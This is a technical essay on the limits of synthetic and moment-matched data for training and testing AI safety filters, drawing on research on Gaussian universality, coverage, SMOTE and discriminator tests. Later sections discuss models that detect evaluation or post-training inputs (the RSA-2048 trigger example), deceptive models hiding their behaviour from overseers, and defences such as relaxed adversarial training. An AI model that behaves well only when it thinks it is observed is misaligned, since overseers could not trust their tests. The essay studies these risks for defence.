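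For means of 0 and 3 and variances of 1, the worst-case error therefore lies between 15.4% and 30.8%, compared with 6.7% for Gaussian classes with the same moments. The lower bound comes from placing 31% of each class at exactly 1.5, the remaining benign inputs at −0.67 and the remaining dangerous ones at 3.67. This preserves the means and variances, but every rule misclassifies half of the inputs at 1.5 because inputs from the two classes are identical there. Also matching the third moment, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, does not lower this bound. Frigyik and Gupta prove the lower bound only for a single feature, and find that the Gaussian assumption becomes more optimistic when the variances differ.

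The upper bound is more reassuring for a developer who has to use Gaussian stand-ins. It comes from an inequality that limits how much of any distribution can lie beyond a given distance from its mean. For a boundary at 1.5, the inequality caps both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at 30.8%. This guarantee is weak, but it holds whatever the shape of the real classes, as long as the stand-ins match their means and covariances.

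The guarantee is of little use for rare dangers. At a boundary of 3.80, the same inequality allows up to 6.5% of benign inputs to cross, about 65,000 false alarms per million inputs, compared with 72 for Gaussian stand-ins. The inequality gives no useful limit on misses, because the boundary is beyond the mean of the dangerous inputs.

Frigyik and Gupta suggest using the upper bound as a check. If a classifier's test error is far above it, either the boundary is far from optimal or the test examples are unrepresentative. They leave open how small the Bayes error can be for given moments. In the example with two kinds of dangerous input, it is about 5%, far below the 50% estimated from Gaussian stand-ins.

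### Why more features might help

These examples have one feature, but real classifiers often use thousands, which can make moment matching work better. A linear classifier scores an input by summing its features, weighted by a vector w. If it sums a thousand roughly independent yes-or-no features with similar weights, the central limit theorem makes the score close to normally distributed within each class. The error rates at any threshold then depend only on the score's mean and variance in each class, which are wᵀμ and wᵀΣw, where μ and Σ are the class's mean and covariance.

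Gaussian universality is the claim that a classifier's accuracy stays the same when Gaussian data with the same means and covariances replace the real data. Mathematicians have proved versions of it for linear classifiers, in the limit where the number of examples and the number of features grow together. If the claim held for the data being replaced, anyone making a synthetic substitute would only need to match the means and covariances.

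The argument fails if the total doesn't average out. This can happen when all the features of an input share a random scale. For example, most word counts are higher in a long message, and adding up more of them doesn't remove the effect of length. Elliptical distributions other than the Gaussian have this property, so at equal base rates they can have the same best boundary as their Gaussian counterparts but different error rates.

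The other way is for training to put a large weight on a few non-Gaussian features. Some proofs assume that this doesn't happen. Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, object that nobody can verify this assumption from the data distribution, because it concerns weights that don't exist before training. They derive a condition on the data instead.

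### Which features have to be Gaussian

In Mai and Liao's model, an input is a sum of many independent factors, each multiplied by a fixed vector. A small, fixed number of the factors are informative, and the rest are pure noise. Each informative factor equals y·s + e, where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, s is that factor's signal strength, and e is its noise, with mean 0 and variance 1. The classifier is linear, and training minimises its average loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure scores) plus a penalty on large weights.

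Mai and Liao prove that, in the limit, the score of a new input is a Gaussian part plus a weighted sum of the e's from the informative factors. The pure-noise factors can have almost any distribution, because they average out. The informative factors don't, since there are only a few of them and a useful classifier has to give them substantial weight. From this they derive separate conditions for two things that a developer might want from Gaussian stand-ins:

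- Equal performance means that a classifier trained and tested on the stand-ins has the same accuracy as one trained and tested on real data. This requires the noise in every informative factor to be Gaussian.
- Equal classifiers means that training on the stand-ins and training on real data produce classifiers that do equally well on any given test set. This requires either Gaussian noise in the informative factors or training with the square loss, which penalises the squared difference between the score and the label.

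A developer who uses the square loss could therefore train on Gaussian stand-ins and get the same classifier as from real data, but an accuracy measured on those stand-ins may not be reliable.

The two classifiers agree because the square loss makes training insensitive to everything except means and covariances, so the classifier trained on real data ignores the same information that the stand-ins lack. This can make the square loss less accurate than other losses. In one of Mai and Liao's simulations, one informative factor had noise of exactly −1 or +1. There, the logistic loss, a common alternative, gave better accuracy than the square loss even with the best possible weight penalty. On the equivalent Gaussian data, the logistic loss had no advantage.

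Matching only means and covariances may lose information that separates the classes. For example, a single informative factor might have a signal strength of √2 and noise of −1 or +1, as in another of their simulations. The factor would be 0.41 or 2.41 in one class and −0.41 or −2.41 in the other, so its sign would separate the classes perfectly. If the noise were Gaussian with the same variance, the lowest possible error would be 7.9%.

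Text features often look more like the first case. The phrase in the earlier example, with its likelihood ratio of 500, is a yes-or-no feature that is strong evidence by itself. Any sensible filter would give it a large weight, so its effect would not average out. Moment matching is probably more reliable for filters that combine many weak clues than for those that depend on a few strong ones.

Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) reach a compatible conclusion from a different set-up in *Are Gaussian data all you need?* They study data that fall into several Gaussian clusters and work out when a single Gaussian could replace them all. It can if the clusters have the same covariance and the labels don't depend on where the clusters are. Even a small correlation between the labels and the cluster means breaks the equivalence, as do strongly different covariances. Their labels come from a rule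 applied to the input, not from cluster membership, so the theorem doesn't directly cover safety filters. But dangerous requests presumably cluster by topic and method, and a filter's labels depend heavily on both.

This also weakens some of the evidence from real data. Pesce and colleagues tested their formulas on three standard image datasets, and the errors closely matched the Gaussian predictions. But the images had first gone through a random transformation, and the labels came from a random rule, unlike the labels a useful filter would have to learn.

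Gaussian replacements work better for predicting a number than for sorting inputs into classes. In a simulation by Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, a linear model predicted a number from 30 features, each with two peaks. With the square loss, the replacements gave the right prediction error even though the model's outputs were clearly not Gaussian. When the loss also included the absolute error, they gave the wrong prediction error. Miss rates and false-alarm rates are not squared errors either, so the exception for the square loss does not extend to safety filters.

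Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, find the same pattern in a simple neural network whose first layer has fixed random weights. When the label depends on only a few directions in the input, the Gaussian replacement fails unless both the training loss and the measure of test error are squared errors. They repair it by adding a few non-Gaussian components along those directions and leaving the rest Gaussian, and prove that this gives the correct errors in the limit.

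The repair suggests that stand-ins should match real dangerous inputs closely along the few directions that separate them from benign inputs, and can match them less closely along the rest. But this requires knowing how real dangerous inputs are distributed along those few directions, and that information is missing.

### Evidence from images

Yaakoubi and colleagues also tested moment matching on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They put 3s and 6s in one class and 4s and 7s in the other, and compared a classifier's performance on the digits with its performance on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. Performance differed substantially between the two, and the scores for real digits did not follow a bell curve. Their theory predicted the real performance well, but it depends on a mathematical conjecture they do not prove. The failure of the Gaussian replacement is an experimental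 result and doesn't depend on that conjecture.

In earlier work on the same digits, however, Loureiro and colleagues found in 2021 that linear classifiers performed about equally well on MNIST images and on matching Gaussians, according to the review in *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (Ghane, Bao and colleagues, 2025). The results may differ because of how the digits were grouped. A class made of 3s and 6s has two clusters, so the features that separate it from the other class may well have two peaks. If so, universality depends on how the images are divided into classes, and a developer would have to check it again for each new grouping.

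The strongest evidence in favour of universality comes from Ghane and colleagues' experiments with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They generated 10,240 small colour images for each of 20 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class, they then drew Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance as the generated images. Across roughly 1,200 training runs, with between 128 and 4,096 training examples per class, linear classifiers reached matching accuracies on the images and the Gaussian samples. This was true both for sorting images into many classes and for telling two classes apart. It was also true with a more common loss function, although they tuned those runs less.

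This result is striking because samples from a Gaussian fitted to pixels have none of the sharp structure of a photograph. It also goes beyond current theory, since the proofs assume that the data vary to a similar degree in every direction, whereas the generated images vary mostly in a few directions. Ghane and colleagues offer the partial explanation that each denoising step seems to shrink differences between images and so keeps extreme values rare, but they leave a full proof as an open problem.

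The experiment provides less evidence about substitutes for real data, because its comparison included no real images. Real images may be less Gaussian than generated ones. Ghane and colleagues mention another study by Loureiro's group in which images from an older type of generator matched their Gaussian counterparts, but real photographs from CIFAR10 deviated from theirs. If this holds for newer generators, a linear classifier trained on generated images may learn little from them beyond their means and covariances.

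The match also means only that the classifiers performed equally well when each was tested on the kind of data it was trained on. Training a classifier on the Gaussian samples and testing it on the images would have tested more directly whether the samples can replace the images.

Finally, these were linear classifiers working on raw pixels. Ghane and colleagues cite work by Refinetti and colleagues showing that neural networks learn higher moments of the data as training continues. Moment-matched stand-ins may therefore be adequate early in a network's training but limit what it learns later, when it would otherwise start to learn from finer structure.

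### Getting the moments right

So far, we have assumed that the means and covariances are exactly right. In practice, someone has to estimate them from real dangerous examples, and a rare class may not have enough. With 400 features, a covariance matrix has 80,200 separate entries. If there are fewer examples than features, the estimated matrix lacks the inverse that the formula for the linear rule requires.

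Cai and Liu's simulations show that this can greatly increase the error rate even when both classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance. They used 200 training examples per class and 400 features, ten of which had different means in the two classes. In one set-up, the linear rule was wrong 1.4% of the time with the true means and covariance, but 42% of the time with estimated values and a standard workaround for the missing inverse. Synthetic data from a Gaussian generator fitted to those 400 examples would reflect the same bad estimate.

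Cai and Liu's own method had an error of 2.3% on the same problem. It uses the estimated covariance matrix but doesn't invert it. Instead, it directly estimates the weights Σ⁻¹(μ1 − μ0), which are only 400 numbers, assuming that most are close to zero. So a developer who is confident that the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance may do better to estimate the boundary directly than to generate stand-ins and train on them.

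Assuming a shared covariance also helps when dangerous examples are scarce. The developer can estimate the covariance from the plentiful benign data and use the dangerous examples only to estimate their mean, which might be possible to do fairly well with thirty examples. But thirty examples are far too few to check whether dangerous inputs vary in the same way as benign ones, and inputs from attackers who reuse templates or disguise their requests probably don't.

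## Real inputs that the generator never produces

Missing coverage is harder to fix than a badly estimated mean, which a developer can correct by finding more real examples. If a generator can't produce some kind of real input, drawing more samples from it won't help. Odunlami and colleagues work out what a classifier can learn about such inputs. They assume covariate shift, so any failure in their results comes from which inputs the generator produces, not from wrong labels.

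### Full, partial and no coverage

Let P be the distribution of real inputs and Q the distribution of synthetic ones. Coverage is full if every set of inputs with nonzero probability under P also has nonzero probability under Q. It is partial if some but not all real inputs fall in a region where Q has zero probability. If all real inputs fall in that region, there is no coverage, and the two distributions don't overlap.

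Under full coverage, the usual guarantees for learning carry over. Suppose p(x)/q(x) is never larger than C. Let h be a classifier trained on n synthetic examples, h* the best possible rule, and err_P the error rate on real inputs. Then, with high probability,

err_P(h) − err_P(h*) ≤ √(2C(ε + c/√n)).

Here ε measures how far the best model of the chosen type falls short of the true probabilities, and c depends mainly on how flexible that type is. With C = 1, this is the guarantee for training on real data. The guarantee holds because a mistake at x matters p(x)/q(x) times as much in reality as in training, and that factor is at most C.

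The size of C can still matter a lot. Suppose a disguise makes up 1% of real requests and 0.01% of synthetic ones. C is then at least 100, which makes the bound at least ten times as large, and if ε is zero, the developer needs at least 10,000 times as many examples to bring it back down. If the ratio has no upper limit but its square has a finite average under Q, Odunlami and colleagues still get a guarantee, but halving the bound takes 256 times as many examples instead of 16.

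These are upper limits, and actual training may do much better. In one simulation, Odunlami and colleagues drew real points from a ring and synthetic points from a disc that contained the ring, then trained 100 small networks on each kind of data. The networks trained on synthetic points improved almost as fast as the others, but with small training sets their results varied much more, because the number of points that landed on the ring varied by chance. They therefore recommend making synthetic datasets much larger than real ones.

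It is hard to know whether a generator can produce every real input. Some older image generators turn a short list of random numbers into a picture, so their outputs probably fill very little of the space of possible pictures, much as a sheet of paper takes up almost none of a room. Diffusion models may give every picture some positive probability, but Odunlami and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify full coverage in a realistic setting.

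### Right on synthetic data, wrong on the rest

Suppose the generator covers only some real inputs. Let h̃ be the classifier that agrees with h* on every covered input and gives the opposite label on all others. It has the lowest possible error rate on synthetic data, err_Q(h̃) = err_Q(h*), and the highest possible error rate on the uncovered real inputs. Odunlami and colleagues prove that any type of model flexible enough to approximate h̃ includes a classifier that is almost optimal on synthetic data and almost as wrong as possible on uncovered real data. If the generator covers no real inputs and the labels are clear-cut, that classifier mislabels nearly all real data.

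More synthetic data doesn't help, and a synthetic validation set won't reveal the difference between h̃ and h*, because they give the same answer on practically every example the generator will produce.

The overall error rate can hide the problem when dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the generator covers only 70% of the dangerous ones, missing all the uncovered ones adds only 0.03 percentage points to the filter's error rate, even though the filter lets through at least 30% of dangerous requests.

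Checking that the synthetic data are close to the real data does not rule out h̃, because two sets of inputs can be very close without overlapping. One common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the synthetic inputs would have to move to become the real ones. Suppose every real input is a number with three decimals, the last of them even, such as 0.412, and every synthetic input has an odd last decimal, such as 0.413. Moving each number by 0.001 turns one set into the other, but a classifier that uses the last digit can be right about every synthetic input and wrong about every real one. Adding more decimal places can make the distance as small as you like without removing the problem. Something similar could happen with text if every synthetic message ended in a full stop and no real one did.

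Such a classifier has to change its verdict abruptly between neighbouring inputs. Odunlami and colleagues restore a guarantee by limiting how fast its score can change, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. Let f(x) be the classifier's log-odds that x is dangerous and f*(x) the true log-odds. Suppose f changes by at most L per unit of distance and f* by at most L*. Around each synthetic input that the classifier gets right, draw a ball of radius

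r(x) = min(|f(x)|/L, |f*(x)|/L*).

Neither score can change sign inside the ball, so the classifier is right about everything in it. If f(x) is 3 and L is 2, for example, the classifier's verdict can't change within a distance of 1.5. If f*(x) is 2 and L* is 4, the correct verdict can't change within 0.5, so the radius is 0.5. Let U be the region that all these balls cover together. Then

err_P(h) − err_P(h*) ≤ P(input outside U).

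Synthetic data with no coverage at all can therefore be good enough, provided every real input lies close to a synthetic one that the classifier gets right by a wide margin. (The proof also assumes that no input is certain to be dangerous or certain to be benign, which keeps f* finite.)

The balls shrink to nothing where either score is near zero, so the guarantee is weakest for the ambiguous inputs around the boundary. A developer also can't calculate the bound, because f* and L* are properties of real inputs that nobody has measured. For text, L* may be huge, since changing one word can turn a harmless question into a dangerous one. Forcing f to change slowly may also leave the model unable to fit the true boundary. With both limits in place, Odunlami and colleagues also prove a bound that does shrink with the Wasserstein distance, much like older bounds for domain adaptation, but they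 consider it too pessimistic to prefer in practice.

### What training does in practice

The theorem shows that a bad classifier exists but doesn't show that ordinary training finds it. Odunlami and colleagues tested whether it does by drawing real and synthetic points from the same disc, with a straight boundary between the classes, and then gradually moving the synthetic disc away.

Moving the disc across the boundary removed one class from the training data, and the error rate on real points jumped from near the best possible to about 50%, almost in a single step. At a shift of around 0.225, some networks still performed as well as possible while others already did no better than chance. Moving the disc along the boundary kept both classes in the training data, and the typical network still did much better than chance after the discs had stopped overlapping, although results varied widely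 between runs. The effect of a gap therefore depends heavily on where it lies relative to the boundary, which a developer without real dangerous data doesn't know.

They also built the bad classifier on purpose by adding mislabeled real points to the synthetic training data. The resulting network's error rate was within 0.17 percentage points of the lowest possible on synthetic data and within 0.16 percentage points of the highest possible on real data.

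Odunlami and colleagues then moved to photographs, using 1,300 ImageNet pictures of each of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, 10,400 in total. A vision-language model described every picture, and image generators drew a counterpart from each description. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each produced a full set of 10,400. HunyuanImage 3.0 produced only 1,000 because it was so expensive to run. The four generators produced 32,200 pictures in total.

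A network trained to tell photographs from generated pictures did so almost perfectly, even though many of the generated pictures look real to people. Training on correctly labelled generated pictures and wrongly labelled photographs again produced the bad classifier. Its error rate was up to 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on photographs. Odunlami and colleagues take both results as evidence that the real and synthetic distributions barely overlap. If they overlapped, the right and wrong labels would conflict, and no network could fit both.

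If a classifier can separate real inputs from synthetic ones almost perfectly, the generator probably doesn't cover the real inputs, but the separation doesn't prove this. The normal distributions N(0,1) and N(5,1) can each produce any value the other can, yet a classifier can tell their samples apart 99.4% of the time. Such coverage would still be of little use to a developer. If the real inputs follow N(0,1) and the synthetic ones N(5,1), inputs near 0 are about 270,000 times as common in the real data as in the synthetic data.

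It is also unclear what the generated pictures lack. The descriptions were meant to give them the same content as the photographs, so the discriminator may have relied on fine texture or other marks of generation unrelated to cats and bears. Such a gap is probably less harmful than a missing kind of animal, because an ordinary classifier might ignore it.

Ordinary training behaved much better than the worst case. Odunlami and colleagues trained networks with 90 different architectures, from 14 families, only on generated pictures. Within each generator, networks with lower error rates on generated pictures also tended to have lower error rates on photographs. The relationship was strongest for Qwen-Image, where a straight-line fit to the synthetic error rates accounted for 92% of the variation in the real ones (r² = 0.92). The researchers conclude that a network like the bad classifier would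 almost certainly never arise in normal training. They attribute this to the built-in tendencies of neural networks, but can't explain why those tendencies help so much.

A developer could reasonably use synthetic error rates of this kind to choose between architectures. They are less useful for deciding whether a filter is safe, because real error rates can be several times as high as synthetic ones even when the two are highly correlated. The pictures also came from eight common, balanced classes, so the correlation may not hold for the miss rate on rare and disguised requests.

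Training on generated images can also work well at a larger scale. *Real-Fake* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained a standard image network only on synthetic pictures of the thousand ImageNet classes, and it classified 70.9% of real images correctly. With ten times as many synthetic pictures, the figure rose to 76.0%, which fits the advice to make synthetic datasets large. But the generator had first been adapted using real ImageNet pictures and their captions, which a developer with no real dangerous examples can't do.

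### Testing whether a classifier can tell the difference

Training a network to separate real from synthetic data is a general method called a classifier two-sample test. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) proposes it partly for judging generators' output. The developer labels each example as real or synthetic, trains a classifier on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are the same and the groups are equally large, no classifier can be right more than 50% of the time except by luck. Accuracy clearly above 50% therefore shows that the distributions differ.

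A discriminator may tell synthetic requests from real ones by a difference that does not affect the decision boundary. For example, it may detect a generation trace, such as a phrase that the language model overuses. If that phrase is equally common in synthetic dangerous and synthetic benign requests, it does not move the boundary.

A pass is even harder to interpret. Suppose a generator is perfect except that it never produces one kind of request, which makes up 1% of real requests. The best possible discriminator is right 50.5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a small advantage over guessing at the 5% significance level, the developer would need about 62,000 test examples. Nobody has that many real requests for help with a biological weapon. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that this kind of test is unsuitable for small datasets, because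 examples used to train the discriminator can't also be used to test it. It adds that accuracy is a weak statistic because it only counts right and wrong answers.

Small tests are nevertheless fairly common. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes a judge that tried to tell 30 real reviews of computer science courses from 30 synthetic ones. After two rounds of changes, its accuracy was 43%, with a 95% confidence interval of 32% to 56%, which is too wide to support a claim that the reviews were indistinguishable. The judge also called 56 of the 60 reviews real, including all 30 synthetic ones. Its low accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the synthetic reviews were realistic, since a judge that calls every review real scores 50% on this test however bad the generator is.

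The discriminator's probabilities contain more information than its accuracy. Let D(x) be its estimate of the probability that x is real. With equal numbers of real and synthetic examples, a well-trained discriminator satisfies

D(x)/(1 − D(x)) = p(x)/q(x),

and with unequal numbers the two sides differ only by a known constant. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) builds a test on this fact. For stand-ins, it has a further use. If the discriminator sees only dangerous inputs, log((1 − D)/D) is an estimate of log(q1/p1), the term that stand-ins add to the classifier's score. A developer could subtract it, or give more weight in training to the synthetic examples that are too rare. Neither correction works for inputs that the generator never produces, because there is no example to give weight to. And both require a sample of real dangerous inputs.

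Developers have begun to apply similar checks to safety data. *Fence* (2026), which describes small language models that act as filters for other AI systems, includes a prompt that asks a language model to tell a real sample from a synthetic one. The prompt tells the model to judge only language patterns, coherence and similar features, and to ignore whether the facts and terminology fit the context. These criteria are sensible for finding traces of generation, but a judge that sees one pair at a time can't detect that a kind of request is missing from the synthetic samples.

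*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to judge whether a prompt looked like a test or like real use, a task similar to a trained discriminator's. In four sets of prompts that test models for deception, the probe classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% as tests. The researchers suggest that it classified fewer prompts in the first set as tests because they are short and resemble real situations. They worry that such tests are less effective than intended, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

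The high percentages are good evidence that these prompts look artificial to the probe, but they don't measure coverage. The researchers compared the prompts with Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, rather than with real cases of deception, so the topic may explain part of the difference. Conversations in which the model had acted deceptively did tend to look more test-like than honest ones. A language model wrote most of Alpaca, so the probe was not just detecting generated text.

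### Why rare cases disappear first

A generator will probably miss rare kinds of input more often than common ones. Suppose one kind of request makes up 0.1% of the real distribution and a developer fits a generator to 1,000 real requests. The sample has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind, and if it contains none, even a generator that copies the sample perfectly will never produce it. A kind that makes up 10% will almost certainly be in the sample.

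If the developer repeats the process, drawing 1,000 requests from each generator and fitting the next generator to them, the chance that the rare kind is missing rises to 73% by the fifth dataset. Its expected share stays at 0.1% throughout, but once a dataset contains no requests of that kind, later ones won't either. Odunlami and colleagues cite 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues showing that repeated training on model outputs erases the tails of the original distribution.

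This repeated loss depends on each dataset replacing the one before it. If the developer keeps the original 1,000 requests in every training set, every kind of request among them remains available in every round. The result is therefore a reason to avoid training generators on generated data alone, but it doesn't show that every use of synthetic data erases rare cases. Keeping the original data doesn't help with kinds of request that were never in it.

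The way developers sample from a generator can also remove rare cases. Language models usually pick each word at random according to predicted probabilities, and developers often lower a setting called temperature to get more reliable text. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. If two options have probabilities of 99% and 1%, the rarer one drops to about 0.01%.

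Wang, Schmedding and Huber (2023), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data*, looked for real cases missing from synthetic copies of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used two generators, StyleGAN-XL and the diffusion-based LSGM, and trained a classifier on each kind of image. The classifier trained on photographs did well on generated images, with 98.7% accuracy on those from StyleGAN-XL, but the classifiers trained on generated images did much worse on photographs. A difference in style alone might be expected to lower accuracy about equally in both directions.

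Their explanation is that the generated images are roughly an easier subset of the real ones. The generators seem to rarely or never produce plausible but unusual combinations, such as a car in the sea. Two other observations support this. Classifiers learned the generated images faster than the real ones, and the classifier trained on photographs found most generated images very easy. The second observation also suggests that distortion was not the main problem, because distorted images should have confused that classifier.

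However, part of the loss may have come from the researchers' filter, which kept only generated images that another classifier had labelled with more than 80% confidence. This step was necessary to get labels for LSGM's images, and the researchers applied it to StyleGAN-XL for a fair comparison, but it probably removed some of the unusual images. Developers of safety filters who discard synthetic requests with uncertain labels risk losing unusual examples too, and the requests they discard are likely to be near the boundary.

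The loss also seems to depend on the generator. Images from StyleGAN-XL made worse training data than those from LSGM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to diffusion models, such as LSGM, covering more of the variety in their training data. A classifier trained on LSGM's images scored 99.1% on StyleGAN-XL's, but one trained on StyleGAN-XL's images scored only 91.1% on LSGM's. Both generators are now old, so the loss may be smaller with newer ones. Adding easy synthetic images to the real training set still improved accuracy slightly, presumably by increasing variety among the common cases.

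Special sampling methods can recover rare cases that a generator has learned but seldom produces. Wang and colleagues point out that these methods fail if the generator never learned the cases, which is more likely when its training set was small. Generators of dangerous inputs usually have small training sets.

### Inputs that nobody can construct

Some inputs are easy to recognise but infeasible to make. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes, from a public code-breaking challenge. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication, but nobody has published the right pair. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses the number to describe a model that behaves badly only when its input contains the factors. Even a developer who understood this model completely couldn't write a test input that triggers the bad behaviour. If someone published the factors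 years later, the model might well encounter them in use.

Odunlami and colleagues had to train a classifier on false labels to make it right on synthetic data and wrong elsewhere. Christiano worries about a model that has learned to look for signs that it is no longer in training, so that it can stop behaving well once it finds them. Such a model would have a reason to rely on a condition that no training input can meet.

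*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* generalises the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. The condition could be as simple as a date after training ended. A generator can put a future date at the top of a page, but it can't write the real news of that day. For some conditions, nobody knows whether any input satisfies them.

Christiano proposes training on descriptions of inputs instead. An adversary, meaning a model that looks for failures, only has to describe an input that would make the trained model misbehave, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without producing it. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer judges how the trained model would behave on an input that fits the description, and training penalises the model if it would behave unacceptably. The overseer is a strengthened version of the model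 itself, with humans involved at least at first.

For this to work, it must be easy for the adversary to find a description that exposes a bad model, and not too hard for a good model to behave acceptably under every description. That rules out some descriptions. No model could pass if the adversary were allowed to describe "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", because the description assumes the failure. Hubinger would rather allow any description and weight it by how likely it is to come true. If α is the description, the penalty depends on

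Pr(α occurs in use) × Pr(unacceptable behaviour, given α).

The adversary looks for the α that maximizes this product. If the factors had a 20% chance of turning up in use, and the model would then almost certainly misbehave, the product would be about 20%. For an absurd description, it would be close to zero.

Both probabilities are hard to estimate. The first requires a good model of the inputs that will occur in use, and developers need stand-ins because they lack knowledge of those inputs. Hubinger argues that the overseer can be quite uncertain about most descriptions, as long as it isn't so uncertain that no model could ever pass. The overseer has to estimate the second probability from the model's internal structure, because it has no examples to run the model on, and a deceptive model might hide the relevant part. In general, determining whether two complicated circuits compute the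 same thing takes a great deal of computation.

The overseer may also share the model's faults, since it is built from the same model. Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that the developers still trust, and searching back through training for the point where the bad behaviour appeared. Even then, the adversary has to generate the right description, which is harder than recognising the input when it arrives, as the model does. Training against the overseer's judgement may also remove only the failures that the overseer can interpret.

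The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is working on a related idea. It hopes to monitor how structure forms inside a model during training and use this to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from a description of the inputs. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate, without needing an input on which the model fails. This is still a research goal, and the estimate would depend on how well the description matches real inputs.

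## Generating dangerous examples from a few real ones or from none

Developers who lack dangerous examples will have to keep generating them until methods like ARC's succeed. A developer with thirty real examples can generate thousands of variations on them, but one with none can only choose something to contrast with the benign data. In both cases, the generator's assumptions determine what the real data don't, and they can affect the decision boundary as much as the data do.

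### What SMOTE produces

SMOTE, the interpolation method mentioned earlier, works on inputs that are rows of numbers. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, break it down into these steps:

1. Pick one real dangerous example at random, the central point X.
2. Find its K nearest neighbours among the other real dangerous examples. K is 5 by default.
3. Pick one of those neighbours at random, X′.
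4. Draw a number w uniformly between 0 and 1.
5. Output Z = X + w(X′ − X).

If X is (2, 10), X′ is (4, 20) and w is 0.25, the stand-in is (2.5, 12.5). The developer repeats this until the dangerous class is large enough, often as large as the benign class.

Suppose that K is so large that every other example counts as a neighbour. With only six real examples, the default setting already does this. X and X′ are then a random pair from the dangerous class, with mean μ and covariance Σ. Since Z = (1 − w)X + wX′, its mean is also μ, but its covariance is

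E[(1 − w)² + w²] Σ = (1/3 + 1/3) Σ = (2/3) Σ.

The synthetic examples therefore cluster towards the middle of the class. Their standard deviation is 18% too small in every direction, and generating more of them doesn't correct this.

This moves the boundary from 1.5 to about 1.61 in the earlier example, which had benign inputs from N(0,1), dangerous ones from N(3,1), equal base rates and both kinds of error weighted equally. The miss rate on real dangerous inputs rises from 6.7% to 8.2%, while a test on more stand-ins of the same kind would give 4.4%. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the boundary barely moves, from 3.80 to 3.79, because it happens to lie where the bunched and real distributions are about equally dense.

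SMOTE has a different problem when K stays fixed at 5 and the number of real examples grows. The five nearest neighbours get closer to the central point, so the stand-ins become near-copies of real examples. Sakho and colleagues prove that the typical distance between a stand-in and its central point is of order (K/n)^(1/d), where n is the number of real dangerous examples and d the number of features. A hundred times as many examples make this distance ten times smaller with two features but less than 5% smaller with 100, so near-copying is mostly a concern when there are few features.

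They also scattered points evenly over a square, ran SMOTE on them, and compared the distance from each synthetic point to its nearest original with the same distance for freshly drawn points. As the sample grew, the synthetic points became more like fresh ones if K grew too, but not if K stayed at 5.

Near-copies of real examples have roughly the right distribution, but they affect the decision boundary in about the same way as exact duplicates, which only give the dangerous class more weight. A very flexible classifier may draw a small, separate region around each known example and classify the dangerous inputs between those regions as safe.

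### The edge of the class and the gaps inside it

A stand-in always lies on the line between two real examples, so SMOTE can't produce anything more extreme than the examples it started from. It also seldom produces inputs near the edge of the class, because one of the two endpoints would have to be even nearer the edge. For a single feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, with random pairing, the stand-ins have density

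q(z) = −2[z log z + (1 − z) log(1 − z)].

The real density is 1 everywhere, but the synthetic examples' density is 1.39 in the middle and only 0.11 at a distance of 0.01 from either end.

Sakho and colleagues prove a version of this for classes that fill a ball in two or more dimensions. At a small distance ε from the edge, the density of the stand-ins is at most a constant times (n/K)·ε^(1/4), so it falls to zero at the edge even though the real density does not. For K = 5, this bound forces the density towards zero only in a region well under 1/n⁴ thick. If K grows like n^(3/4), the thickness of that region approaches 1/n. Raising K to avoid near-copies therefore widens the region near the edge where stand-ins are scarce.

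The dangerous inputs that most resemble benign ones are often at the edge of the dangerous class. If the generator seldom produces them, log(q1/p1) is strongly negative where the boundary should run. The boundary then shifts into the dangerous class, and the miss rate rises. For this reason, several variants of SMOTE, such as Borderline-SMOTE, generate more examples near the benign class.

Interpolation can also put stand-ins where no dangerous input belongs, because averaging two attack methods doesn't usually give a third. Suppose there are two kinds of dangerous input, one around −3 and the other around 3, with benign inputs in between, and the developer has four examples of each kind. Each example has only three neighbours of its own kind, so two of its five nearest dangerous neighbours must be of the other kind. Around 40% of the stand-ins then lie between the two groups, many of them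 among the benign inputs, and the classifier learns to flag harmless inputs.

### Does it help in practice?

Generating extra examples of a rare class usually doesn't help much, at least for tables of numbers. Sakho and colleagues compared rebalancing methods on 13 such datasets, mainly with random forests, which combine many decision trees. They scored each model by the area under its precision–recall curve, which does not depend on a threshold. Training on the original data worked best on 11 of the 13 datasets.

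They then discarded most of the rare class to make the imbalance more extreme, which gave 18 more datasets. Rebalancing beat the original data on only six of all these datasets, and most of those six were very imbalanced. The table gives the scores on three of the six and the average over all six. Their variant of SMOTE fits a Gaussian to a central point and its neighbours and samples from it, so it can produce inputs beyond the real examples.

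| Dataset and share of rare class | Original data | Duplicated examples | SMOTE | Local Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud, 0.2% | 0.776 | 0.787 | 0.773 | 0.747 |
| Phoneme, 1% | 0.198 | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.269 |
| California, 1% | 0.298 | 0.277 | 0.242 | 0.322 |
| Average of six datasets | 0.388 | 0.395 | 0.391 | 0.409 |

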